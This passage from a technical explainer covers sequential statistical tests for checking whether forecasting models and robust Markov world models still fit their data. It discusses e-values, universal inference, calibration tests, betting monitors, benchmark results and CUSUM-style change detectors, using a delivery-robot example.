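Wₙ = [q₁(x₁) × … × qₙ(xₙ)] / [p₁(x₁) × … × pₙ(xₙ)].

The product in the denominator has a second meaning. By the rules of conditional probability, it equals

m(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) π(θ) dθ,

the density that the model gives to the whole record once it has averaged over the prior π. If the rival is also a Bayesian model, Wₙ is the Bayes factor between the two, the usual Bayesian measure of relative evidence.

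The rival must also make its predictions sequentially. The preprint *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) proves that sequential predictions yield valid e-processes, whereas codes designed to minimise regret in general do not. One such code, normalised maximum likelihood, scores a complete record using the parameter that fits it best. Its distribution for a 100-day record generally differs from the one it gives for the first 100 days of a longer record, so it does not correspond to any series of daily bets.

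Within that rule, the designer can choose any rival: a simple statistical benchmark, an older version of the model, or a flexible learner trained on recent outcomes. Liu and colleagues generate an alternative automatically by fitting a mixture over the model's own parameter values for predictive accuracy. If no single value describes the data, this mixture tends to stay spread out while the ordinary posterior narrows. Their test is for a fixed dataset, but a mixture refitted each day on past data could serve as the gambler's rival. The gambler's wealth grows only while the rival predicts better than the model, so the monitor cannot detect a misfit that both share.

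### A guarantee averaged over the prior

The bet is fair if the data come from m. In other words, nature first draws θ from the prior and then produces every outcome with that value. Ville's inequality then bounds the false alarm probability under m, which is an average:

∫ Pr(alarm | θ) π(θ) dθ ≤ α.

A false alarm probability that averages 5% over the prior can be much higher at some parameter values, provided that the prior gives them little weight. Values with at least a 50% chance of a false alarm can make up to 10% of the prior probability, and values where a false alarm is certain can make up to 5%.

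Suppose the designers are confident that the robot's forecasts are nearly unbiased, and they give θ a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The rival is the same model with a prior standard deviation of 1. In truth θ is 0.5, which is five prior standard deviations from the mean but still a value that the model allows. After n days the wealth is

Wₙ = √((1 + 0.01n)/(1 + n)) × exp(49.5Sₙ² / ((n + 1)(n + 100))).

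The wealth's expected logarithm reaches ln 20 on about day 59. By then the true average error is 0.5, but the model's posterior still puts the bias at only about 0.19. In the long run both models' estimates of θ approach the true value and their forecasts converge, so the wealth settles at the ratio of the two prior densities at that value, here about 24,000. This ratio exceeds 20 whenever the bias is larger than 0.33 in either direction. For every such θ an alarm is certain, even though the model allows for the true process. The prior gives these values a total probability of about 0.1%, so they barely affect the average.

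This problem is part of a longer debate about whether checking the data repeatedly affects Bayesian evidence. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) derives the false alarm bound for data from the null hypothesis averaged over its prior. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) explains that the bound holds for every distribution in the null hypothesis if the Bayes factor is a martingale under each of them, which it calls "a very stringent requirement". The Bayesian t-test meets this requirement with suitable priors on the parameters that both hypotheses share. In *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), the null hypothesis is that two versions of a product do not differ, and the prior describes the possible differences. The false alarm bound is unconditional, while the bound on missed differences holds on average over the prior. When an operator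 monitors a Bayesian model, the prior belongs to the null hypothesis, so the false alarm bound holds on average over the prior.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the prior represents. If a company runs thousands of robots whose biases vary as the prior describes, at most about 5% of them will ever raise a false alarm. A single robot has only one bias, so the 5% expresses the designers' beliefs about it rather than a frequency. The alarm in the example is still informative, because the model's prior made it forecast badly for two months. That is worth knowing in a design like that of Bengio and colleagues, where safety depends on the posterior, but the alarm does not mean that no parameter value fits.

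### A guarantee for every parameter value

Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan introduced a bound without the average in 2020 under the name universal inference. Its sequential version, described in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), replaces the Bayesian model's density with the best fit that any parameter value achieves in hindsight:

Uₙ = [q₁(x₁) × … × qₙ(xₙ)] / maxθ p(x₁, …, xₙ | θ).

Uₙ reaches 1/α with probability at most α, whichever θ is true. This holds because the maximum is at least as large as the density at the true θ, so Uₙ is at most the wealth of a gambler who bets against that θ alone, and that wealth reaches 1/α with probability at most α.

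The alarm disappears in the example with a bias of 0.5 because the rival there is an average over the same family of distributions. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so Uₙ never rises above 1. The monitor now responds only to a rival that describes the data better than every parameter value, such as one that allows the bias to drift.

The rival has to learn as it goes, while the model is now fitted to all the data on which it is judged. As a result, ln Uₙ is lower than ln Wₙ by roughly (d/2) ln n for a regular model with d parameters. If a rival with the same parameters to learn raises ln Wₙ by 0.125 a day, Wₙ takes about 24 days to reach 20, while Uₙ takes about 39 days if the model has one parameter and about 240 if it has ten. For a neural network with millions of parameters, the method is impractical both because of this delay and because the guarantee requires the true maximum of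 the likelihood. An optimiser that stops short of the maximum makes the denominator too small and can cause false alarms.

Published estimates of how much efficiency or power universal inference loses mostly concern its original version, which splits a fixed dataset, chooses the rival model on one part and tests on the other. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) estimates that the method loses a factor of about 2 to 4 in efficiency on simple parametric problems where the ordinary likelihood ratio test also works. *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (2024) cites two studies that found the test potentially very conservative and a third that judged its power reasonable. The disagreement matters less where no standard test exists, since universal inference requires almost no regularity conditions.

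As a compromise, designers can average over the prior for some parameters and require the false alarm bound to hold at every value of the parameters whose prior they trust least. A later section considers robust models, which start from a set of admissible distributions.

### Checking the shape of the errors

Both Wₙ and Uₙ require a rival forecast. The probability integral transform (PIT) lets a monitor look for common kinds of misfit without building a second world model. If Fₙ is the model's cumulative distribution function for day n, the PIT is

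uₙ = Fₙ(xₙ),

the probability that the model gave to an outcome no larger than the one observed. A value of 0.9 means that the round took longer than the model expected in 90% of cases. If the forecasts are right, the PITs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. For discrete outcomes, this requires a random draw within each jump of Fₙ.

A histogram of past PITs shows how the forecasts err. If rounds take longer than forecast, the histogram slopes upwards to the right. An overconfident model's distributions are too narrow, so outcomes land in the tails too often and the histogram is U-shaped. An underconfident model's distributions are too wide, which produces a hump in the middle. The table gives the expected shares for a standard normal forecast.

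| True distribution of the errors | PIT below 0.1 | PIT between 0.4 and 0.6 | PIT above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Mean 0.5 (biased forecast) | 4% | 18% | 22% |
| Standard deviation 1.5 (overconfident) | 20% | 13% | 20% |
| Standard deviation 0.67 (underconfident) | 3% | 30% | 3% |

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, turn this histogram into an e-process. Any probability density f on the interval from 0 to 1 is a fair bet on the PIT, because its average under the uniform distribution is 1. Each day they estimate f from the past PITs, and the bet pays f(uₙ) on the new one. This amounts to betting on a rival forecast that corrects the model's own for the pattern of its past errors. They estimate f with either a beta distribution, a two-parameter family that can take all the shapes in the table, or a kernel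 density estimate, which smooths the past values without assuming a particular shape. They always mix a small uniform share into the kernel estimate to protect against bankruptcy.

In simulations with 360 observations, Arnold and colleagues compared these bets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard fixed-sample test of uniformity. That test detected biased forecasts more often, while the bets detected errors in the spread more often. Overall, the bets had similar power only if they could raise an alarm at any point in the run. They had less power than the fixed-sample tests when only their final value was used.

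### Weather forecasts at German stations

Arnold and colleagues then applied the kernel version to forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and precipitation at 22 German weather stations, made 24, 48 and 72 hours ahead. They started from 50 runs of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' model and corrected their bias and spread using a statistical fit to data up to the end of 2008. The remaining data, up to March 2014, covered 1,855 to 1,896 days per station. They used the first 366 of these days only to form an initial estimate of the PIT density for the bets.

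At many stations the e-values gave decisive evidence against the corrected forecasts, and tracking them over time showed patterns that were not visible in a single histogram. On the island of Helgoland, temperatures were often higher than the 24-hour forecasts suggested. The evidence grew in the first half of most years and stalled in the second, because the bias occurred only from January to June. The forecasters had fitted separate corrections for April to September and October to March, which did not match this pattern.

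The 24-hour wind forecasts for Schwerin are the strongest case for continuous checking. At the end of the record, the PIT histogram looked nearly uniform and the e-value was close to zero, although it had exceeded 10⁷ at the end of 2011. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the direction of the bias later reversed. The opposite biases cancelled out in the histogram, and the e-value fell because the test kept betting on the old direction. An operator with a threshold of 20 would have received an alarm before the reversal. The study covers 198 combinations of station, variable and lead time, and Schwerin is one of a few that the article presents in detail. Dividing the 2011 e-value by 198 to allow for that selection leaves about 50,000.

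A falling e-value is therefore no evidence that a model has begun to fit, because the misfit may just as well have changed into one that the current bet does not match. Farran's PITMonitor, described in a later section, instead tests whether the distribution of the PITs stays the same over time. The preprint *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) applies calibration e-values to economic forecasts, many of which look several periods ahead. Daily bets on such forecasts overlap, so simply multiplying them is no longer valid. A later section covers this problem.

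### What a uniform histogram can hide

A bet on the shape of the histogram does not use the order of the PITs. Suppose the robot's errors have the right overall distribution, standard normal, but each has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's error. The histogram is flat in the long run, so the estimated density settles at 1 and the bet neither gains nor loses money. But today's error helps predict tomorrow's, and the model does not use it. A bet on a rival model that forecasts tomorrow's error with a mean of half today's error and a variance of 0.75 increases log wealth by 0.144 a day on average, so wealth reaches 20 after about 21 days.

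Even independent and uniform PITs do not prove that a forecast is right. For example, rain might fall on half of all days, independently of the day before, and add one standard deviation to the length of a round, while dry weather subtracts one. If the model states the same 50:50 mixture every morning, its PITs are exactly uniform and independent. No bet based on past PITs can make a profit on average, although the forecast is wrong every day given that day's weather. A rival forecast that uses the weather would reach 20 in about nine days. Arnold and colleagues include a similar example and note that their tests measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and not how well a forecast uses the available information.

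### Testing a correction chosen in advance

Sometimes engineers know how a model is likely to go wrong. If the robot receives a heavier battery, they may expect its rounds to take longer by a certain amount and write a corrected forecast before any new data arrive. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections*, a preprint, builds a sequential test for this situation. The correction is a nonnegative function h(x, y) of the input x, such as the day's route, and the outcome y. It reweights the original forecast p₀ to give

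pₕ(y | x) = h(x, y) p₀(y | x) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each observation multiplies the wealth by pₕ/p₀. The logarithm of the wealth is thus the corrected forecast's total lead in log score, the standard measure that rewards a forecast for the probability it gave to what happened. An operator who sees the wealth pass 20 can reject the original forecast in favour of the correction. The 5% guarantee holds however the inputs arise, even if someone selects them in response to earlier results.

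Choi shows that the growth rate for a given input is

KL(q ‖ p₀) − KL(q ‖ pₕ),

where q is the true distribution and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log score lost by forecasting with another distribution in its place. The correction therefore gains evidence whenever it is closer to the truth than the original forecast, even if it is not exactly right. A proposed shift in the mean gains on average if it has the right direction and is less than twice the true shift.

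The preprint tests this on synthetic data with 5,000 runs of 200 observations each. A shift of 0.45 here is a little over half a standard deviation for a typical input.

| What changed | Correction tested | Runs with an alarm | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | shift of 0.45 | 3.4% | 15 |
| Shift of 0.45 | shift of 0.45 | 100% | 16 |
| Shift of 0.45 | shift of 0.225 | 100% | 23 |
| Shift of 0.45 | shift of 0.9 | 81.8% | 16 |
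| Shift of 0.45 | variance × 1.8 | 61.9% | 55 |
| Shift of 0.6 | variance × 1.8 | 97.2% | 36 |
| Variance × 1.8 | shift of 0.45 | 14.1% | 13 |
| Heavier tails, same variance | variance × 1.8 | 19.1% | 30 |

In the last four rows, the alarm supports the wrong kind of correction. A shifted mean and a larger variance both produce large squared errors, so a test for larger variance also responds to a shifted mean. When the rounds had only become longer, an engineer who proposed wider forecasts would still get an alarm supporting them in 97% of runs. In the last two rows, more than 5% of runs raise an alarm even though the growth rate is negative, because a few extreme observations can push the wealth over the threshold before it declines. With heavier tails, a single observation supplied enough evidence for an alarm in 72% of the runs that raised one. An alarm therefore justifies rejecting the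 original forecast, but the engineer needs further checks before adopting the correction.

Choi's experiments use an original forecast that is known exactly. With a fitted model, the null hypothesis is that the fitted forecast itself is right, so an error left over from training can cause an alarm even if nothing has changed since deployment. Many models also need simulation to estimate the normaliser Z(x), and even an unbiased estimate is unsafe because its random error raises the average of 1/Z. If independent daily estimates have a standard deviation of 10%, each bet multiplies wealth by about 1.01 on average under a correct model, instead of 1. After 300 observations the mean wealth is about 20, and Ville's inequality no longer applies. Choi recommends dividing by a proven upper bound on Z(x), which keeps the false alarm guarantee but slows the growth of evidence.

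The test also takes each input as given. If the robot starts to receive more of the difficult routes but the model predicts every route correctly, the wealth will not grow, however unusual the mix becomes.

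## Monitoring a world model of states and actions

So far the delivery robot's model has forecast one number a day. To choose its moves, the robot needs a model that predicts the result of each action, such as where it will be after trying to turn left in a crowded corridor. Engineers often write such a model as a Markov decision process, which gives a probability distribution over the next state for each current state and action. Verification software can prove statements about the model, for example that a certain policy avoids collisions with probability 0.99.

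A monitor for such a model observes a history of alternating states and actions. The model gives a distribution for the next state before it occurs, so the gambler from the earlier sections can bet on each new state. The null hypothesis covers only how the world responds to actions, not how the robot chooses them. The test therefore stays valid even if the robot changes its policy during the run.

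A model learned from a limited record is almost certainly a little wrong, and a monitor that tests the model's exact probabilities will eventually raise an alarm for that reason alone. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) therefore monitor robust models in their preprint *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*. A robust model gives a set of admissible distributions after each history instead of a single one. An interval model, for instance, gives a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. A process is consistent with the model if its true next-state distribution always lies in the set. The process may follow a different member of the set at every step, so this null hypothesis is broader than the Bayesian one in the last section, where one parameter value holds for the whole run. The false alarm bound holds for every consistent process, with no averaging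 over a prior.

### Fair bets against a set of distributions

A bet that pays e(x) if the next state is x is fair against a set U if its average payoff is at most 1 under every member:

Σ e(x) p(x) ≤ 1 for every p in U.

Kurečka and colleagues assume that there are finitely many states and that U is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. The sum is linear in p, so a bet that is fair at the corners is fair everywhere in U. The wealth, the alarm threshold of 1/α and Ville's inequality work as before. The monitor can raise the alarm at once if a state occurs that has probability zero under every admissible distribution.

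Kurečka and colleagues prove that polytopic robust models never require a monitor more elaborate than a betting monitor. For every monitor with a false alarm probability of at most α, there is a betting monitor with the same bound that raises its alarm no later on any history the model allows. This is not true of all null hypotheses, since for some large ones, e-processes that combine many games do better than a single game. The proof uses the fact that if two processes are consistent with a polytopic robust model, so is a process that follows the first for a while and then continues with a mixture of both. By a known theorem, when a null hypothesis has this property, any e-process can be replaced with a single game whose wealth is always at least as large.

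The theorem shows that a good betting monitor exists, but finding one is a separate problem because the best bets depend on the unknown true dynamics.

### A walk in the wind

The preprint's running example is an agent that tries to step left or right along a line of cells. In the model, a step succeeds with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves the agent one cell in the opposite direction. The robust version of the model allows any success probability between 0.65 and 0.85. A wind actually blows to the right, so steps to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and steps to the left with probability 0.55, both outside that interval.

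Suppose that the agent always steps right, and that the gambler buys a ticket that pays 1.1 after a success and 0.4 after a slip. The admissible distribution most favourable to her has a success probability of 0.85, and even then the average payoff is

0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995,

so the bet is fair. In the windy world its growth rate is

0.95 ln 1.1 + 0.05 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045,

and her wealth reaches 20 after about 67 steps.

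The best fair bet against this wind pays 0.95/0.85 = 1.12 after a success and 0.05/0.15 = 0.33 after a slip, and it needs about 59 steps. If the model had stated exactly 0.75, the best fair bet would have needed only about 21. A tolerance of 0.1 thus nearly triples the wait, even though the actual error is twice the tolerance.

### From weights to fair bets

A working monitor has to find such bets by itself in every state. Kurečka and colleagues divide the task into two steps. First, any method, even a neural network, gives each possible next state a positive weight for how strongly to bet on it. A fixed rule then converts the weights into a fair bet. The false alarm guarantee depends only on this rule, so badly chosen weights can delay an alarm but can't push the false alarm rate above 5%.

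One such rule, the scale construction, divides every weight by the highest average weight under any admissible distribution. The resulting payoffs keep the same proportions as the weights, and their worst-case average is exactly 1.

The other rule, reverse information projection, first rescales the weights so that they sum to 1 and form a rival forecast q. It then finds the admissible distribution p* closest to q, which is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ p*), and pays q(x)/p*(x). To see why this bet is fair, imagine moving from p* a small way towards some other admissible distribution p. The divergence from q cannot fall, because p* is already the minimum. Its initial rate of change is

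1 − Σ p(x) q(x)/p*(x),

so this quantity is at least 0, and the average payoff under p is at most 1. If q happens to be the true distribution, no fair bet grows faster. Kurečka and colleagues also prove that every fair bet against a polytope is matched or improved, outcome by outcome, by some bet of this form.

The two rules differ most where the model is right. Suppose that steps to the right succeed with probability 0.80, which is admissible, and that the gambler has learned this. Under reverse information projection, p* equals q because q is already in the set, so the bet pays 1 whatever happens. Under the scale construction, she might weight each outcome by its true probability divided by its probability at the centre of the interval, which is 0.75 for success and 0.25 for failure. Her bet then pays 1.04 or 0.78, and her log wealth falls by about 0.019 a step on average. A model is often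 wrong in some states and adequate in others, and losses in the adequate states can cancel gains elsewhere. The scale construction avoids these losses only if all the weights are equal.

For interval models, both rules take little computation. The scale construction starts from the lower limits and assigns the remaining probability to the outcomes with the highest weights first. The projection multiplies q by a common factor and moves any value outside its limits to the nearest limit, with the factor chosen so that the result sums to 1. For a general polytope, the projection requires convex optimisation, and the scale construction needs only a linear program.

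### A separate bet for every transition

The weights can depend on different parts of the history, and the choice of parts affects the alarm time far more than the conversion rule does. The most thorough option is to learn every transition probability separately. *Sequential One-Sided Hypothesis Testing of Markov Chains* (Fields, Javidi and Shekhar, 2025) does this for a single known Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one. The test uses plug-in betting, with a rival forecast estimated from the transitions seen so far. As α tends to zero, the average wait with a suitable estimator approaches that of a test given the true chain in advance.

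Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, extend the approach to a set of admissible chains. They prove that, for small α, any valid test has an expected wait of at least about ln(1/α)/D, where D measures how far the true chain is from the nearest admissible one. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the states, each weighted by how often the true chain visits it. Their test attains this limit as α tends to zero. The data must come from an ergodic chain, one that keeps returning to every state and settles into stable long-run frequencies.

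At ordinary error levels, learning the transitions takes up most of the wait. In simulations at the 5% level, Sethi and colleagues report average waits of 666 steps for 32 states, 2,517 for 64 and 9,701 for 128. Each doubling of the states nearly quadruples the wait, roughly matching the growth in the number of transitions. For 64 states, tightening the error level from 10% to 1% raises the wait only from 2,370 to 2,865 steps. The error level, α, has little effect because the threshold is the sum of ln(1/α), which is 3.0 at the 5% level, and an allowance for having estimated every transition, which is at least 4,032 for 64 states.

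This allowance also makes the test far stricter than its stated level. In a five-state example, the test raised no false alarms in 100 runs. Sethi and colleagues then used importance sampling, a technique for simulating rare events, to estimate the false alarm probability at about 10⁻³⁰, compared with the 0.05 that the design permits.

Including actions adds a further restriction, which is that the policy must be fixed and known. To test a model of Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, Sethi and colleagues treat each pair of state and action as one state of a larger chain. The null hypothesis then includes the policy, which in their test chooses actions at random. A deployed robot that learns as it goes does not meet this condition, because its policy changes.

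### Scoring the predictions

At the other extreme, *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that reduce each prediction and its outcome to a single score. "Alignment" here means agreement between a model and the system it describes, not whether an AI system shares human goals. One of the paper's scores is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and what happened. With two possible outcomes it equals 2(1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave the outcome that occurred. In the line world, a successful step scores 0.125 and a slip scores 1.125.

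The monitor tracks the average score and surrounds it with a confidence sequence, so the output is a range for the model's expected score and not an alarm. The method makes no assumption about the environment, and the monitor only has to store three running totals. A single score is hard to interpret, however. Even a perfectly correct model of the line world has an expected Brier score of

0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125 = 0.375,

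because the steps really are random. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also compare the model's score with that of a reference model and wait until the range for the difference excludes zero.

They tested this on eight Markov chains from the benchmark suite of PRISM, a program for verifying probabilistic systems, with five runs of up to 1,000 steps each. When they replaced each transition probability with its rescaled inverse, so that rare transitions became common, the monitor selected the true chain after 29 to 52 steps on average. When they instead added a little random noise to the probabilities, it took 71 to 105 steps on five chains and reached no decision on the other three. These comparisons used the true chain as the reference, which an operator would not have. A third version of the monitor gives extra weight to chosen transitions, such as those that leave a region the verifier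 assumed to be safe.

### An error that cancels out

A score can miss a large and systematic error. Suppose that the agent in the line world chooses left and right equally often.

| Action | Success according to the model | True success |
|---|---|---|
| Step right | 75% | 95% |
| Step left | 75% | 55% |
| Average over both | 75% | 75% |

The model is wrong by 20 percentage points at every step, but outcomes with a stated probability of 0.75 occur exactly 75% of the time. The average Brier score is 0.375, the same as without wind. Wind also leaves the average unchanged for every other score that depends only on the stated probabilities and on which of them belonged to the outcome that occurred. If the agent picks its direction at random, independently of the past, any bet based only on this information is as fair in the windy world as in the model, so the chance that it ever raises an alarm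 is at most 5%. A gambler who knew the wind and could bet on the direction would need about 83 steps to raise an alarm, even against the robust model.

A flat PIT histogram can hide an error in a similar way, as the last section showed with the weather. Here the error is hidden because the score leaves out the direction of the agent's movement, which the monitor observes at every step.

The cancellation depends on the policy. If the agent steps left 90% of the time, successes occur in only

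0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 59%

of steps, below the lowest admissible value of 65%. A score-based bet can now grow, at up to 0.0077 a step, and reaches 20 after nearly 400 steps. The same monitor can therefore detect the same wind under one policy and miss it under another.

### Bets on features

Kurečka and colleagues propose a middle way. The designer describes each possible next state x by a short list of numbers φ(x), called features, such as its coordinates or the probability that the model gave it. The weight of x is then

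w(x) = exp(θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θ_dφ_d(x)).

The monitor uses the same parameters θ in every state, so what it learns about the wind in one cell immediately improves its bets in all the others. If one of the features is a coordinate, a single parameter can express "bet on the cell further to the right".

Nobody knows the best θ in advance, so the monitor uses an equally weighted mixture of 300 values of θ, which it draws at random before the run. The false alarm guarantee holds no matter how few values it draws.

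For a mixture over all values of θ, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, Kurečka and colleagues prove that after T steps the logarithm of the wealth trails that of any fixed θ by at most

|θ|²/(2σ²) + d ln(1 + 2BTσ) + d/2,

where B is the largest absolute value of any feature. The loss grows only with the logarithm of T, so it becomes negligible compared with ln(1/α) if α is small enough. At the 5% level the bound promises little. For two features with B, σ and |θ| all equal to 1, it allows a loss of 16.7 by step 1,000, more than five times the 3.0 that an alarm requires. It also doesn't cover the version with 300 random values, which could miss the useful region of θ if there are many features.

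The actual loss can be much smaller. The table gives the average alarm times that Kurečka and colleagues report for a line of 13 cells, with the robust model, α = 0.05 and an agent that steps left 90% of the time.

| What the bets depend on | Steps with the best fixed parameters | Steps when the monitor has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| The true dynamics, known in advance | 130 | – |
| Predicted probabilities and coordinates | 175 | 350 |
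| Brier score | 650 | 1,200 |
| Current cell, action and next cell | – | 2,100 |

Learning doubles the coordinate monitor's wait from 175 steps to 350, which corresponds to a loss of about 3 in log wealth. The transition-wise monitor could eventually bet as well as the one given the truth, but it learns slowly because it has to learn the same wind separately in all 13 cells, and in 130 steps the agent visits each cell only ten times on average. The score-based monitor has little to learn, but even its best bets are weak.

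### The benchmark experiment

Kurečka and colleagues then compared the designs on 23 environments: 18 Markov chains from the PRISM suite, with between 4 and about 19 million states, and five gridworlds with wind. The true chain generated the data, and the monitor was given an altered model. The nine kinds of alteration include swapping the largest and smallest probabilities, moving nearly all the probability to one outcome, and adding noise of up to 0.05. Some models gave exact probabilities, and others allowed a band of 5% or 10% around each one. They tested 925 cases in total, each on 300 traces of 10,000 steps at the 5% level.

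In 148 of these cases, the model was unaltered or its band still contained the truth, so any alarm would be false. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% in all 148.

The benchmark for detection was a reference monitor that was given the true dynamics and always placed the fastest-growing fair bet. The comparison covers only the 210,221 traces in which this monitor raised an alarm, so it leaves out any misfit too small for the monitor to detect in 10,000 steps. The mixture of linear monitors, with features built only from the predicted probabilities, missed 5.0% of these traces. A scoring-rule monitor, converted into a test by reverse information projection, missed 15.8%. A transition-wise monitor, adapted in the same way from that of Fields and colleagues, missed 21.5%.

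The differences in speed were smaller. The mixture was faster than the transition-wise monitor on 20.4% of the traces and slower on 12.0%, and most of the rest were ties. The transition-wise monitor did well on small models whose states recur often. The scoring-rule monitor was faster with reverse information projection than with the scale construction on 77.2% of the traces, although it detected more traces overall with the scale construction. The choice between the two rules hardly mattered for the mixture.

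The right features helped a lot in the gridworlds. A mixture that could also use coordinates detected nearly twice as many traces as the mixture without them, 3.0 times as many as the scoring-rule monitor and 5.6 times as many as the transition-wise one. The original test of Sethi and colleagues detected none. But the wind in these worlds always blows in one direction, and a bet on coordinates can express that kind of error. The experimenters knew this when they chose the features.

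The same monitor could fail to detect a different wind. Suppose the wind blows right in the left half of the line and left in the right half, and the agent spends equal time in both halves and chooses each direction equally often. A bet with a single parameter for "further to the right" then gains in one half and loses in the other, so no fixed value of the parameter makes wealth grow in the long run. The designer could add a feature for the half of the line, but only after thinking of this kind of wind. An easier precaution is to split the starting money between several designs, including a slow transition-wise one. Splitting it equally between three designs lowers log wealth by at most ln 3, or about 1.1, compared with putting it all on the best one.

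Most of the alterations in the benchmark are also obvious, and all of them are present from the first step. The results therefore provide little evidence about subtle errors, or about a world that changes after months of good predictions.

### Learned world models

All the models in these experiments are explicit tables of transition probabilities. Kurečka and colleagues suggest that their method could also monitor learned world models such as Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning system whose neural world model represents what it observes partly in discrete codes. There are finitely many codes, as the theory requires, and the network's internal vectors could serve as features. Kurečka and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

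A neural network compresses each camera image into a code, so a monitor that bets on the next code can only detect errors that show up in the codes. If the network gives an open door and a glass door the same code, the monitor cannot distinguish them. The monitor would also need a set of admissible distributions. An engineer could train several networks and admit every mixture of their predictions, which gives a polytope. But networks trained on the same data can share a mistake, and the true distribution may then lie outside the set from the start.

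## Detecting a change after a long period of good fit

The monitors described so far start with one unit of money and bet from the first day. This works best if the model is wrong from the beginning. A deployed model may instead fit for years and then fail because a road closes or a sensor ages, and by then the monitor may have almost nothing left to bet.

Suppose the delivery robot's forecasts are right for 2,500 days and then become too low by 0.5 standard deviations. While the model fits, a gambler who bets on exactly this shift sees her log wealth fall by an average of 0.125 a day. By day 2,500 it averages −312.5, which corresponds to wealth of about 10⁻¹³⁶. After the change, her log wealth rises by an average of 0.125 a day, so she needs about 2,524 days, or almost seven years, to recover the loss and reach the alarm threshold of 20.

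The standard normal mixture avoids most of this loss because it keeps the money it bet on shifts near zero. But it has lost the money it bet on shifts near 0.5, so it detects the change only when the average error over the entire record is far enough from zero. This takes about 400 days, compared with 36 if the shift had been there from the start.

### Restarting the bet

Because the date of the change is unknown, the gambler can't wait until that date to start betting. Change detectors in effect start a new bet every day instead. The two classical detectors differ in how they combine these bets. Let Bₙ again be the payout per unit staked on day n.

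The CUSUM procedure, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for quality control, restores the gambler's wealth to one unit whenever it has fallen below that:

Cₙ = Bₙ × max(Cₙ₋₁, 1), with C₀ = 0.

Cₙ equals the wealth of a gambler who happened to choose the most profitable starting day so far. Its logarithm is a running sum that resets to zero whenever it becomes negative, which is why the method is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum.

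The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, from the 1960s, pays in one new unit every day, whatever has happened before:

Rₙ = Bₙ × (Rₙ₋₁ + 1), with R₀ = 0.

Suppose a new gambler arrives each morning with one unit, while all the earlier gamblers keep playing. Rₙ is their combined wealth. For example, errors of 1, −1 and 1 on the first three days give payouts of 1.45, 0.54 and 1.45. C is then 1.45, 0.78 and 1.45, and R is 1.45, 1.31 and 3.37.

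After 2,500 days of good fit, the early gamblers are ruined, but those who arrived recently still have most of their money. Both procedures need to store only one number if all the gamblers place the same bet on any given day. If each gambler instead learns from the data since her own arrival, the monitor has to keep a separate account for every starting date.

### The cumulative Bayes factor

Bayesian forecasters reached nearly the same recursion from another direction. West and Harrison (1986), in *Monitoring and adaptation in Bayesian forecasting models*, describe a scheme that monitors a forecasting model, rejects outliers and adapts the model to abrupt changes. *Scalable Bayesian modeling, monitoring and analysis of dynamic network flow data* (2016) gives the details for web traffic. Let Hₙ be the probability density that the standard model gave to the latest observation, divided by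 the density from an alternative model. The monitor multiplies these ratios over the last h observations and chooses the h that makes the product smallest. This minimum follows the rule

Lₙ = Hₙ × min(Lₙ₋₁, 1).

Since 1/Hₙ is a likelihood-ratio bet against the standard model, 1/Lₙ is exactly the CUSUM statistic. The monitor also tracks the run length, the number of observations that contribute to the current minimum. It intervenes when Lₙ falls to a threshold such as 0.1 or when the run length reaches a set limit, and then starts again from 1. *A Bayesian decision approach to model monitoring and cusums* (1994) describes a one-sided CUSUM as, in many cases, a sequence of Wald's sequential tests, in which a new test begins whenever Wald's inspector would accept the batch and stop.

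A threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a wealth of only 10. For the robot and a suspected shift of 0.5, a standard approximation gives a false alarm about every 110 days. This rate is tolerable in West and Harrison's setting because an alarm there need not stop anything. After an alarm in the web-traffic version, the forecasting model temporarily gives less weight to old data, so it relearns faster. *Bayesian forecasting of multivariate time series* (2019) calls the approach "arguably most effective" among methods of this kind and computationally almost trivial.

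### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, show what these procedures guarantee when nobody can write down the exact distribution of the data. An e-detector is a nonnegative statistic Mₙ such that, if there is no change,

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping time τ, that is, for every rule that decides when to stop from the data so far. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic meets this condition. By time τ, exactly τ gamblers have each brought one unit, and under the null hypothesis none of them can expect to hold more than she brought. The CUSUM statistic meets it too, because the wealth of the richest gambler is never more than the wealth of all of them together.

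Now let N be the first time that M reaches a threshold A. If N could be infinite under the null hypothesis, the average run length (ARL) would be infinite and there would be nothing to prove. Otherwise M_N is at least A, so

A ≤ E[M_N] ≤ E[N],

and the ARL is at least A. The same reasoning, applied to a monitor that stops at step m if it has not done so before, bounds the probability of a false alarm within the first m steps by m/A.

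The proof does not require independence or a single null distribution. It works for any daily bet that is fair given the past, including the bets against robust models in the last section. With such bets, an engineer can turn a monitor that starts at deployment into a change detector by changing one line of the recursion. An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, which helps when the size of the change is unknown.

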